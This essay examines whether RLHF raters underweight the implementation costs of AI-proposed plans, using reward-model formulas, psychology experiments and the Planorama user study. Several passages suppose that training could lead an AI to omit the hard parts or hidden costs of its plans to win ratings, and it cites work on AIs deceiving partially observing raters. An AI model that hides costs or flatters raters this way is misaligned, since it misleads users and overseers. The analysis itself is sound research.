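# Do human feedback raters underweight the implementation costs of AI-proposed plans?

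## How ratings become rewards, and four ways a cost can go missing

Companies train AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants partly on human judgments. A rater, who may be a paid annotator, an expert or an ordinary user, picks the better of two outputs, and training makes the AI more likely to produce the kind of output that raters pick. When the output is a plan or a program, the rater usually judges it before anyone has carried it out, and so can read about the promised benefits before most of the costs have appeared. If raters give those costs too little weight, an AI trained on their choices will learn to propose things that look better than they turn out to be. Whether raters do this is unsettled, and most of the evidence comes from studies designed to answer other questions.

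Implementation cost is the time, money, upkeep, errors and risk involved in carrying out a proposal and living with the result. For a family's move to another city, it includes weeks of packing and a month of double rent. For code, it includes the hours other programmers later spend understanding it before they change it. For a business opening in a second country, it includes licences, local hiring and the attention managers take away from the home market.

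### From comparisons to a trained AI

The standard method for turning ratings into rewards is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions from examples. Next they collect preference comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses and the rater's choice, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. In the last step, the language model responds to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person looks at the responses in this step, since the reward model scores them in place of the raters. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the last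 step.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a text into a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here *r* is the score of each response and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(*r* of the chosen response − *r* of the rejected one). Pairs that the reward model ranks the wrong way round add much more to this average than pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin, which add almost nothing. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities. A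 comparison therefore shows only that a rater put one plan ahead of another, not whether either plan is good.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula and notes that they often don't hold in practice. Two of them are that a single number captures a preference and that it doesn't matter which annotator gave the rating. The first matters particularly for costs, because when a rater weighs a plan's benefit against its cost, the dataset contains only the result.

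More importantly, the last step of standard RLHF rewards a plan without anyone carrying it out. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's actions change the world and its rewards depend on the result, so an agent that takes an inefficient route receives less reward later in the same run. In standard RLHF, as Lambert explains, an episode consists of one prompt and one response, and the whole response gets one score. The plan's cost can therefore affect training only through the rater's guess about it. *RLHS* (2025) defines this guess as the "foresight value", the utility that a person expects based on their own prediction of what will happen.

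Two textbooks describe the limits of that guess. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are judgments people make under instructions and time pressure, and that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the reward model approximates preferences rather than the true reward, which nobody observes.

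RLHF is now only one part of training. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. This works well for mathematics or for code that has tests. But no program can check in advance whether a particular firm has the staff to carry out a strategy, so the proposals with the largest implementation costs are probably the ones for which training still depends on someone's judgment.

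### Two plans for one clinic

Suppose a small clinic asks an AI how to reduce missed appointments. Plan A is a new booking system with a patient app. Over a year, it would bring in $10,000 from appointments that patients now miss, and it would cost $8,000 to buy, install and run. Plan B is to send text-message reminders from the existing system, which would bring in $7,000 and cost $2,000. Plan A's net value is $2,000 and Plan B's is $5,000, so the clinic should prefer Plan B.

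Now take a rater who scores each plan as its benefit minus *w* times its cost. A rater with *w* = 1 counts every dollar of cost as a dollar. At *w* = 0.3, plan A scores 10 − 2.4 = 7.6 and plan B scores 7 − 0.6 = 6.4. The gap is 1.2, and the formula gives a 77% chance that this rater picks A. (The exact percentage depends on treating a thousand dollars as one unit of score. If a thousand dollars were worth half a unit, the chance would be 65%. The order of the plans would not change.)

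The two plans tie at *w* = 0.5, where both score 6. Above that, the rater leans towards B even while underweighting costs; at *w* = 0.6, A's chance is 35%. Underweighting therefore produces a wrong choice only when *w* is smaller than the expensive plan's extra benefit divided by its extra cost, here 3 divided by 6. If the extra benefit is almost as large as the extra cost, slight underweighting reverses the ranking, but the clinic loses little. The losses grow when *w* is far below 1.

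A reward model that fits this rater's choices well will put A 1.2 ahead of B. The last step of training can then widen a modest majority into near-unanimity. The AI's training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where π is the set of probabilities with which the AI gives each response, the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies the starting odds of A against B by *e* raised to the power of the score gap divided by β. If the AI began by proposing each plan half the time, then at β = 1 it ends up proposing A 77% of the time, just like the rater. At β = 0.25 the odds are about 121 to 1. Nearly a quarter of the ratings favoured B, and the AI almost never suggests it.

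### Four explanations for the same choice

A different rater comparing the same two plans has *w* = 1 and so counts costs in full, but the AI's description of plan A mentions only the licence fee of 2 thousand dollars. It leaves out the transfer of patient records, the staff training and the support contract. The rater sees 2 of A's 8 units of cost, scores A at 8 and B at 5, and picks A about 95% of the time. This rater weighs costs correctly but prefers the worse plan more firmly than the rater who ignores 70% of every cost.

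So there are at least four possible explanations for a rater choosing plan A. The cost may be hidden because nothing in the response reveals it; *When Your AIs Deceive You (2024)* formally analyzes the related case of raters who observe only part of what happened. The rater may see the cost but underestimate it, for instance by reading "transfer the patient records" and imagining an afternoon's work. The rater may know that the cost is 8 and still underweight it because the app is appealing and the cost comes later, a pattern that psychologists have studied in several forms. Or the cost may fall on someone else, such as the receptionist who will re-enter the records in the evenings.

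Underweighting a cost is not always clearly distinct from the cost falling on someone else. For a paid annotator, every implementation cost falls on a stranger, and an annotator who gives it little weight for that reason is underweighting it from the user's point of view. A clinic manager who rates the plan, by contrast, may report their own interest with complete accuracy while the work falls to the receptionist. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* observes that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral "human preference", and that the resulting score can behave like a hidden social welfare function, a rule for trading off different people's interests that nobody openly chose. The interests of people who do the work but never rate plans count in that function only if the raters think of them.

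The four explanations also call for different remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) says human oversight of very capable AI should aim for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons behind an output and could reflect on it without limit. Understanding would reveal hidden costs and correct low estimates, and reflection might correct underweighting. Neither would help the receptionist unless someone also told the rater whose costs to count.

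The difference between 77% and 95% does not settle the question, because a rater with *w* = 1 who estimates every cost at 30% of its true size also gives the plans exactly 7.6 and 6.4. So does a rater with *w* = 1 who can see only 30% of each plan's costs, and so does a manager who bears 30% of each cost and counts that share in full. All of them agree with the original rater on every pair of plans, because the weight and the perceived cost enter the score only as a product. No number of further comparisons of the same kind would distinguish between them.

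*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates this problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Experimenters had interpreted the frequent offers of an even split as a taste for fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six types of proposer, combining two motives (pure self-interest and a strong concern for fairness) with three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those are purely selfish. Manski also points out that a researcher who misjudges how young people form their expectations of the payoff to schooling may wrongly conclude from their choices that they do not care about the payoff. In the same way, someone who assumes that raters know what a plan costs will mistake an error in their estimate for indifference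 to the cost.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove more generally that any behaviour is compatible with any goals, given enough freedom in describing how the person turns goals into actions. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because the simplest accounts include absurd ones, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. An account with the goals exactly reversed is also about as simple as the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring someone's goals requires some assumption about the person's goals or reasoning that observation cannot supply.

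With the right assumption about how people choose, an algorithm can learn their goal even when their expectations are wrong. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person comparing two short clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The person wants the robot to reach the treasure quickly but wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, and so prefers the clip in which the robot heads left, away from the treasure. If people choose by adding the value of what happens in the clip to the value they expect afterwards, an algorithm that fits the two quantities separately can recover the goal from many choices. Ratings of plans seem poorly suited to this method, because the rater of a clinic plan reads a text and sees none of the work, and so has to imagine the whole cost.

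### What evidence would separate them

Research on sales tax has measured this kind of weight. Most American shops leave the tax off the shelf price and add it at the till, so buyers see this small cost only after deciding what to buy. In *Attention Variation and Welfare*, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2016) had 2,998 consumers shop online for household goods under no tax, their usual local tax, or three times that tax. On average, the shoppers reacted to the usual tax as if it were 25% of its size, a measured *w* of 0.25. At the triple rate, *w* rose to just under 0.5, so the weight is not a fixed trait of a person and may well be higher for plans with large and obvious costs. The measure does not identify the cause of the underreaction. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones point out that inattention, forgetting, rounding and a wrong belief about the tax rate would all produce the same kind of number.

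*Salience and Taxation* (Chetty, Looney and Kroft, 2009) describes an experiment in a Californian supermarket where the sales tax was 7.375%. For three weeks, the researchers added tags with the tax-inclusive price to about 750 products, and sales of those products fell by about 8% relative to products without the tags. In a survey about which goods were taxed, the median respondent got 7 out of 8 right, so most shoppers knew about the tax but had left it out of their decisions. Similarly, if raters change their choice after a cost is disclosed, that does not prove the cost was hidden from them, because a reminder can also sway people who already knew.

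Disclosing a cost can also leave people's choices unchanged. In *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?*, Allcott and Knittel (2019) gave new-car shoppers information about fuel economy in two experiments and found no effect on the average fuel economy of the cars the shoppers later bought. This is evidence against hidden or misjudged running costs in this market, at least of the kinds the information addressed. It doesn't show whether buyers were already accounting for fuel costs properly or cared about them less than an outsider would expect.

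Manski's remedy is to ask people what they expect instead of inferring it from what they choose. Applied to plan A, with its true cost of 8, two such questions and one change of circumstances would give each explanation its own pattern:

| Explanation | Rater's estimate of A's cost | Estimate after reading a list of every step | Choice if the rater has to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cost | Too low | About 8 | A |
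| Low estimate | Too low | Still too low | A |
| Underweighting | About 8 | About 8 | A |
| Cost falls on someone else | About 8 | About 8 | B |

Real raters will mix these patterns. People who have to pay probably also read more carefully, so the last column is most informative for raters who have already given a correct estimate. For those raters, one can also measure *w* by changing the figures in the plan and seeing how much their choices change. At *w* = 0.3, raising A's stated benefit from 10 to 11 increases the chance that raters choose A from 77% to 90%, while raising its stated cost from 8 to 9 lowers that chance only from 77% to 71%. These changes correspond to shifts of 1 and 0.3 in the score difference, and dividing the second by the first gives *w*. Chetty and colleagues similarly divided the response of beer sales to a tax added at the till by the response to a tax already included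 in the shelf price.

An ordinary preference dataset contains prompts, pairs of responses and the raters' choices. It doesn't record the rater's estimate of a plan's cost, who would bear that cost, or the true cost. To establish that an estimate was too low, someone has to carry out the plan and measure the cost.

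## What experiments on human judgment predict

In some psychology experiments, people underestimate a cost, or know it but give it little weight. In others, they judge losses and unfamiliar ideas more harshly than the facts seem to justify. Feedback raters compare two texts in a few minutes and carry out neither. Hardly any of the participants in these experiments did that, and the difference is enough to reverse the best-known result.

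### Forecasting your own work and other people's

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect a project to go as planned while knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses when they would submit. On average they expected to need 33.9 more days and took 55.5. Four others had still not submitted two semesters later, so the average leaves out the worst cases. Fewer than a third met their forecast. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as badly as it could, and about half missed that date too.

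The students forecast 61% of the time they needed. If the clinic's rater underestimated both plans' costs by the same proportion, they would still score plan B, the text reminders, higher than plan A, the booking app (5.8 against 5.1), and would pick the app about a third of the time. Students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.77). Someone with this bias can still tell which of two plans is more work, and goes wrong mainly when weighing the work against the benefit.

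In another of the studies, students thought aloud while making a forecast. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the task, and 3% were about possible obstacles. An AI's plan similarly describes a series of steps that each succeed, so its readers might become just as optimistic.

But people who read about someone else's task overestimated how long it would take. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a description of another student's computer assignment, with the deadline, that student's forecast, and either the student's plans, the student's record on earlier assignments, or both. The students doing the assignment expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5. Even observers who saw only the plans predicted 8.0, and 59% of them wrote down possible problems, compared with 10% of the students doing the work. Overall, the observers' predictions were no more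 accurate than the students' own.

A paid annotator is like the observers, while a user who rates a plan before following it is like the student with the assignment. The annotator could therefore give the same plan a higher cost estimate than the user would. If the clinic's rater overestimated every cost by a quarter, as the observers did with time, the chance of picking the app would fall to about 1%.

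*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* offers a reason for the difference. In its theory, people underestimate a task because they enjoy looking forward to an easy one, and this pleasure outweighs the later harm from planning badly. As the theory predicts, paying people for accurate forecasts reduces the bias, and paying them to finish quickly increases it. A person who will do none of the work gets no such pleasure from believing it is easy.

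I would not take the observers' caution for granted in raters, though, for two reasons.

The observers knew the deadline and were judging a kind of assignment they did themselves every term, whereas few annotators have ever moved a clinic's patient records. The observers' forecasts correlated with the student's own forecast (0.57 to 0.65). If an AI's plan greatly underestimates the time needed, raters may add a margin to its estimate and still end up too low.

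*Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, describes it as robust across personal, academic and work tasks. Comparison with past projects can help, and the paper reports that construction planners have reduced overruns by starting from the results of comparable earlier projects. When Buehler and colleagues had students connect their own past experience to the current task, the optimism disappeared, but the forecasts were no more accurate, because as many were too long as too short. That would still help a reward model, since errors in both directions tend to cancel out over many ratings.

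### When a good benefit makes the risk look small

A rater may also reach a low estimate of a plan's implementation costs without thinking about the steps at all. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues try to explain why people who think a technology is very useful usually think its risks are low, even though useful things are often risky. They suggest that people judge both usefulness and risk from one overall feeling about the technology.

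In their first experiment, people who had to answer quickly linked high benefit with low risk more strongly than people who had time to think. In the second, people read a short description of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives that covered only the risk or only the benefit. Those who read that the benefit was high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, even though the description didn't mention it. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021), Efendić and colleagues repeated the second experiment with a much larger sample and again found that people inferred risk and benefit from each other.

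Of the classic findings, this one seems to apply most directly to raters, because they are often in a hurry and plans usually include more about benefits than about what could go wrong. The main doubt is whether people have feelings about a booking system comparable to those they have about nuclear power. If they do, an AI that described the hard parts of its plan would lose points both for the risk and for the benefit, since information about high risk lowers people's estimate of the benefit. Training would then lead the AI to leave the hard parts out.

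### Knowing that something is hard and choosing it anyway

People may choose a bad plan because they underestimate its implementation costs or because they give those costs too little weight. Liberman and Trope looked for underweighting in *The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations in Near and Distant Future Decisions* (1998). Desirability is how much a person wants the end result, and feasibility is how easy it is to reach.

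*Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) gives more detail on the most realistic of their studies, in which students at Tel Aviv University chose assignments for a psychology course. Some topics were interesting, such as romantic love, and others were dull, such as the history of social psychology. The readings were either in Hebrew, the students' own language, or in English, which was harder for them. Each student chose one assignment to begin immediately and one to begin nine weeks later, with a week to complete each. Students accepted duller topics in exchange for easier readings when choosing the immediate assignment, and did the reverse when choosing the later one.

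In another study, people estimated how many hours they would spend on activities such as studying, paid work and watching television. They planned 67.5 hours for the following week and 81.5 hours for a week a year away. For the following week, people who planned more academic work planned less of everything else (a correlation of −0.42). This trade-off disappeared for the distant week, as if people planned each activity without considering the time needed for the others.

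The students with the assignments knew which readings were in English, so they could see the difficulty. Trope and Liberman suggest that many overoptimistic decisions come from underweighting feasibility rather than from overestimating it. They add that this would explain why people don't learn from late projects, because finding out that a task is harder than expected changes little if difficulty barely affected the decision.

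A related experiment separated the size of a prize from the chance of winning it. People bid on gambles with a 10% to 90% chance of winning and average payouts of $4 to $10. They bid most for likely small prizes when they would play the same day, and most for unlikely large prizes when they would play two months later. A plan with a very large benefit and a small chance of working is like a gamble on an unlikely large prize.

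The theory behind these studies, construal level theory, holds that people think about distant events in terms of their purpose and about near events in terms of the steps involved. An event can be distant because it is far off in time, happens to someone else, or is hypothetical. The plan a rater judges is hypothetical and would be carried out by someone else, so the theory predicts that raters will give too much weight to the plan's purpose and too little to the steps it requires.

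Later tests have cast doubt on that explanation. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments by 78 laboratories with 11,775 participants. In the replication of the first of the 1998 studies, 2,941 people imagined everyday actions either tomorrow or next year and chose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions than those who imagined tomorrow, by 0.92 standard deviations in 1998 and 0.08 in the replication. If scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen person from the "next year" group would have chosen more abstract descriptions than one from the "tomorrow" group 74% of the time in 1998 and 52% in the replication.

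For social distance, which matters more for raters, the difference was opposite to the prediction, at −0.27. Calderon and colleagues traced this to the abstract descriptions, which also sounded more positive. After they corrected for that, the difference was practically zero.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory, attributes the replication's result to inattentive participants, poor translations and people answering in a second language, and reports a new study that found an effect of time. An earlier review by Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction*, had found medium-sized effects across the published experiments. However, Calderon and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the same data by Maier and colleagues, which estimated that the effect on abstract thinking was near zero after correcting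 for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

The replication did not test the choice between an easy assignment and an interesting one. FORRT, which keeps a database of replications, lists it as the only attempt to replicate the 1998 paper and marks it as failed. Independent replications of the theory's effects on behaviour have given mixed results. The pattern in the assignment choices may therefore be real even if the theory's explanation is wrong, but there is now less reason to expect the same pattern in a new setting such as rating.

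In the four experiments of *The impact of desirability and feasibility considerations for self and others*, people gave desirability more importance when they predicted other people's preferences or chose for them, and gave feasibility more importance when they chose for themselves. *Desirability or Feasibility* (2012) proposes the same difference for people who decide on someone else's behalf. A paid annotator does something very similar, and two competing plans usually start at the same time, so this difference seems more relevant to rating than a nine-week delay.

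It could also offset the observers' tendency to overestimate time. An annotator who overestimates the work by a quarter and gives it half its proper weight acts as if *w* were 0.625. In the clinic example, that annotator would still favour the reminders, but only slightly.

### What else the money could do

Even when a plan includes its price, the rater may not consider the opportunity cost, which is what the money could otherwise buy. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, asked 150 students whether they would buy a DVD for $14.99. 75% said they would when the alternative was worded as "not buy", compared with 55% when it was worded as keeping the $14.99 for other purchases, which is the same thing.

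The next experiment looks more like a preference comparison. People could choose a $399 iPod, a $299 one with less storage, or neither. Among those who chose an iPod, 37% took the cheaper one. That share rose to 73% when the cheaper iPod's description ended with the reminder "leaving you $100 in cash". In the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between the two scores changes by about 1.5, which is more than the lead that the clinic's rater gave the app at *w* = 0.3. The pattern was the same with real money. When students who had just earned $10 chose between a $10 mug and a $3.99 mug, the reminder raised the cheaper mug's share from 40% to 60%.

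Drawing attention to the extra cost had no clear effect. Business students chose between a $700 stereo and a $1,000 stereo, and 59% took the cheaper one. When the words "spend $300 more" were added to the expensive stereo, 51% took the cheaper one, a difference that could easily be chance. When "leaving you $300" was added to the cheaper stereo, 82% took it. This second phrase seems to have made people think of other things to buy. In a similar experiment, 30% of the people who saw a reminder of this kind mentioned such purchases when listing their reasons, compared with 13% of those who did not see one.

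Frederick and colleagues also had some students list every advantage and disadvantage they could think of before choosing, but the reminder still raised the cheaper stereo's share from 70% to 86%. Asking raters to write out the pros and cons of two plans may therefore fail to correct any underweighting of implementation costs.

These findings transfer fairly well to raters, because the participants also read short descriptions and most of them spent nothing. The comparison is weaker in that the participants were choosing for themselves. They could easily think of other uses for $100, but an annotator has little idea what a clinic would do with the $6,000 that plan B saves, and even less idea what its receptionist would do with a free afternoon. Reminding raters of these other uses might therefore help less than reminding shoppers, and without a reminder raters might neglect them more.

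### Reasons to expect too much caution

Research on losses predicts that raters will overweight costs. According to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979), people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, by a common estimate about twice as strongly. If raters treated a plan's costs as losses, *w* would be about 2 and the clinic's rater would almost never choose the app. Delay should strengthen this caution. Trope and Liberman cite several experiments in which delay reduced the value of monetary gains more than the pain of monetary losses.

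However, a rater loses nothing when a clinic buys software. In *Self–Other Decision Making and Loss Aversion* (2012), Polman reported eight studies and found that people are less averse to losses when they choose for others. Raters' caution may also apply to only some costs. Frederick and colleagues cite the economist Richard Thaler's argument that people give forgone gains less weight than money they pay out. A rater might then object to the app's licence fee but barely notice the weeks of staff time, for which the clinic receives no invoice.

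Evaluators can also be too hard on new ideas. In *The Bias Against Creativity* (2012), Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo made some participants feel uncertain by telling them a lottery would decide whether they got extra pay. These participants said they valued creative ideas, but a test of reaction times showed that they associated creativity with bad things more strongly than they did practicality. In a second experiment, participants whom the researchers had made less tolerant of uncertainty rated a running shoe that adjusts its fabric to cool the foot as less creative.

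Experts show something similar with real proposals. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) describes a grant competition that Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran at a leading medical school. They assigned proposals to reviewers at random, which gave 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field.

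These reviewers resemble raters in that they judged other people's plans from a text and would carry out none of them. But they penalized novelty, and novel plans don't always cost more. Hiring another receptionist is a more familiar answer to missed appointments than a formula for overbooking, and it is probably more expensive, so a rater who distrusts novelty could prefer the more expensive plan. The lower scores from reviewers in the same field may tell us more about costs. Specialists may see difficulties that others miss, in which case general annotators would be too generous to most technical plans. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the specialists were right or just stricter.

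### Human ratings of AI business proposals

*The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024) compared business ideas from humans and AI. The researchers held a contest for ideas on the circular economy, in which companies reuse materials instead of throwing them away, and used GPT-4, released in 2023, to write competing ideas under human guidance. Three hundred outside judges each scored 13 of the 234 proposals. The human ideas scored higher on novelty, but the ideas written with GPT-4 scored higher on strategic viability, financial value, environmental value and overall quality.

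Strategic viability is the criterion closest to implementation, since it concerns whether a business could make the idea work. The judges therefore thought the AI ideas were easier to carry out. The AI ideas were less novel and may really have been more practical. But GPT-4 also writes fluently, and the affect heuristic predicts that a favourable impression of a well-written text would raise its scores on several criteria at once. The scores fit both explanations, because none of the criteria was an estimate of cost and the judges rated texts rather than working businesses. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may write proposals that are better, more persuasive or both.

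In a later experiment, reported in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people screen 48 real proposals for a 2024 competition on health equity. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. With either kind of AI recommendation, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. On subjective criteria, they followed the recommendation 12 points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded alike to the AI help.

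The extra rejections show that advice can make evaluators stricter, at least when it points out reasons to reject. The effect of the rationale is more worrying for ratings of plans, because whether a particular organisation could manage a plan is often a matter of opinion, and the AI that wrote the plan also writes the case for it. A rater has minutes to check that case. Evaluators with money at stake take much longer, and Lane and colleagues cite a survey in which venture capital firms spent an average of 118 hours on due diligence for a deal.

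The experiment recorded the screeners' decisions, not whether the proposals would have worked. Research on AI business advice has occasionally measured outcomes as well. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya access to a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp and tracked their revenues and profits. They found no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while owners whose businesses were doing badly ended up about 8% worse off than similar owners without the adviser. Both groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they picked and how they carried them out. A rater who sees only the text of the advice cannot observe either difference.

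## Plans that users chose and plans that worked

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge a plan from its text. Using an online interface called Planorama, they had 126 people choose between two plans for the same task, gave them one to follow, and recorded how they did. The plans people preferred were hardly more likely to help than the ones they rejected. People tended to pick the plan that looked like less work, so their mistakes don't seem to come from ignoring effort.

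### How Planorama measured whether a plan helped

The researchers chose 150 maths word problems and 150 trivia questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, got wrong without a plan. Answering a typical trivia question requires combining several facts, for example to find the number of stars on the flag of the country where the spouse of the singer of "Wrecking Ball" is a citizen. For each question, one of four language models wrote two plans of about three steps each. The plans explained what to work out but did not give any answers.

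Users saw a question and two plans, and either picked the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly or called it a tie. The software then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice, and revealed it one step at a time. They had 180 seconds and could use a calculator for maths or a Wikipedia search tool for trivia. Users earned course credit or $1 a question, and the 12 who did best on accuracy and speed each won another $50. The study produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

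That comes to between seven and nine attempts per plan, few enough that one plan could look better just because stronger users happened to get it. Nobody could try both plans for a question either, since they would know the answer after the first attempt. Balepur and colleagues dealt with this by using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of the test-takers and the difficulty of the test items together. Here, an item is a question combined with one of its plans. The chance that a user gets an item right on the first try is

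$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_{\text{acc}}(\theta - \beta_{\text{acc}})\big)$$

where θ is the user's skill, β is the item's difficulty, and γ is how sharply the item separates strong users from weak ones. The function σ is the same one as in the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap between skill and difficulty in place of the gap between two scores. For correct answers, the method also predicts the time taken:

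$$\text{average of } \log(\text{seconds}) = \mu + \gamma_{\text{time}}(\beta_{\text{time}} - \theta)$$

Both difficulties come from a single number for each item, rescaled once for accuracy and once for time. An item therefore counts as easier if users get it right more often, more quickly, or both. Since the two plans in a pair belong to the same question, the plan with the lower difficulty is the more helpful one. If six out of eight users succeed with each plan, but the users of one plan did worse on all their other questions, that plan gets the lower difficulty because weaker users succeeded with it just as often.

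Balepur and colleagues used a statistical fit to estimate how to weigh lost time against wrong answers, rather than asking users how many seconds they would give up to avoid a mistake. However, preferences still predicted helpfulness poorly when the researchers repeated the analysis with plain averages, or with accuracy or time alone.

### What users picked and how they did

The plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one in 52.0% of the maths pairs and 55.7% of the trivia pairs, counting a tie as half a match. With 150 pairs, random guessing would usually score within 8 percentage points of 50%, so neither result is clearly better than chance.

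These figures may understate the users' judgment somewhat, because the measure of helpfulness is uncertain. Five runs of the fitting procedure produced the same winner in every pair, so the calculation is stable, but eight new users per plan might still produce a different winner. If the study identified the truly better plan in only three-quarters of the pairs, users who spotted it 60% of the time would agree with the study's result 55% of the time. Balepur and colleagues show that the better plan in each pair led to clearly better results than the worse one, but sorting plans by their results guarantees some gap.

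Another comparison avoids the problem. The software assigned plans at random, so some users followed the plan they had picked and others followed the one they had rejected. Users were about equally accurate and fast either way. This also rules out the possibility that each person knew which plan suited them but the majority vote hid it. The comparison would have detected a large advantage for the preferred plan, though it could have missed a small one.

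An earlier study of coding had a similar result. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), 243 programmers worked with AI assistance. Measures of which suggestions they preferred correlated with how helpful they thought the AI was, but not necessarily with how well they performed.

### Reward models and GPT-4o on the same plans

Balepur and colleagues also had six reward models score the plans. All six ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. They also asked GPT-4o which plan in each pair would help a person more. For each of the seven models, the table gives the share of pairs in which it chose the plan that users preferred and the share in which it chose the plan that helped users more.

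| Judge | Preferred plan, maths | Preferred plan, trivia | More helpful plan, maths | More helpful plan, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of users | – | – | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 68.7% | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| QRM | 60.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| GRM | 53.3% | 64.3% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Skywork | 66.7% | 66.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Nemotron | 54.0% | 59.7% | 60.0% | 50.7% |
| InternLM2 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 57.3% | 52.7% |
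| ArmoRM | 56.7% | 59.7% | 56.7% | 52.0% |

Balepur and colleagues conclude that reward models are better at predicting what people prefer than what helps them. In trivia, all six reward models fit this pattern, averaging 63% for preference and 52% for helpfulness. In maths, only QRM and Skywork do, and the averages are 58% and 56%. The six results are also not independent. Two reward models often chose the same plan in more than 80% of pairs, probably because developers trained them on similar data.

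GPT-4o was slightly better than the users at picking the more helpful plan. The researchers suggest that someone who won't do the task may judge it with less bias, which would fit Buehler's experiment, where the observers were cautious. But GPT-4o led by 7 points in maths and less than 1 in trivia, and chance could easily explain both leads.

Having GPT-4o try the plans was a better guide to which ones helped people than asking its opinion, at least in trivia. The researchers built an agent that let GPT-4o follow each plan itself, using the calculator and search tool. The plan that worked better for the agent also worked better for people in 57.3% of maths pairs and 62.7% of trivia pairs. The trivia figure is the study's highest for predicting helpfulness, and it gives some support to proposals for training on simulated outcomes.

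The reward models did worst on the agent's own results. They chose the plan that helped the agent in only 35% to 43% of pairs, so a developer using one of them to select plans for this agent would have done better by choosing at random.

### Flaws that appeared when someone followed the plan

In 129 of the 300 pairs, most users preferred the less helpful plan. The researchers read all 129. In one, the question was which country the sport played by the Auckland Aces comes from. Users preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when one user tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page about "Super Smash". The other plan split the question into two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it got the answer.

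Another question asked for the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. One plan was to find his "major films", and the other was to find his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second wording, but it led five of them to the page for *John Carter*, which was a flop. A third of the people with that plan got the question wrong, while everyone with the other plan got it right.

These implementation costs are hidden in a strict sense, because a reader can't tell from the plan how a search engine will respond to a query. Even an expert who read the plan for an hour might not have predicted the response.

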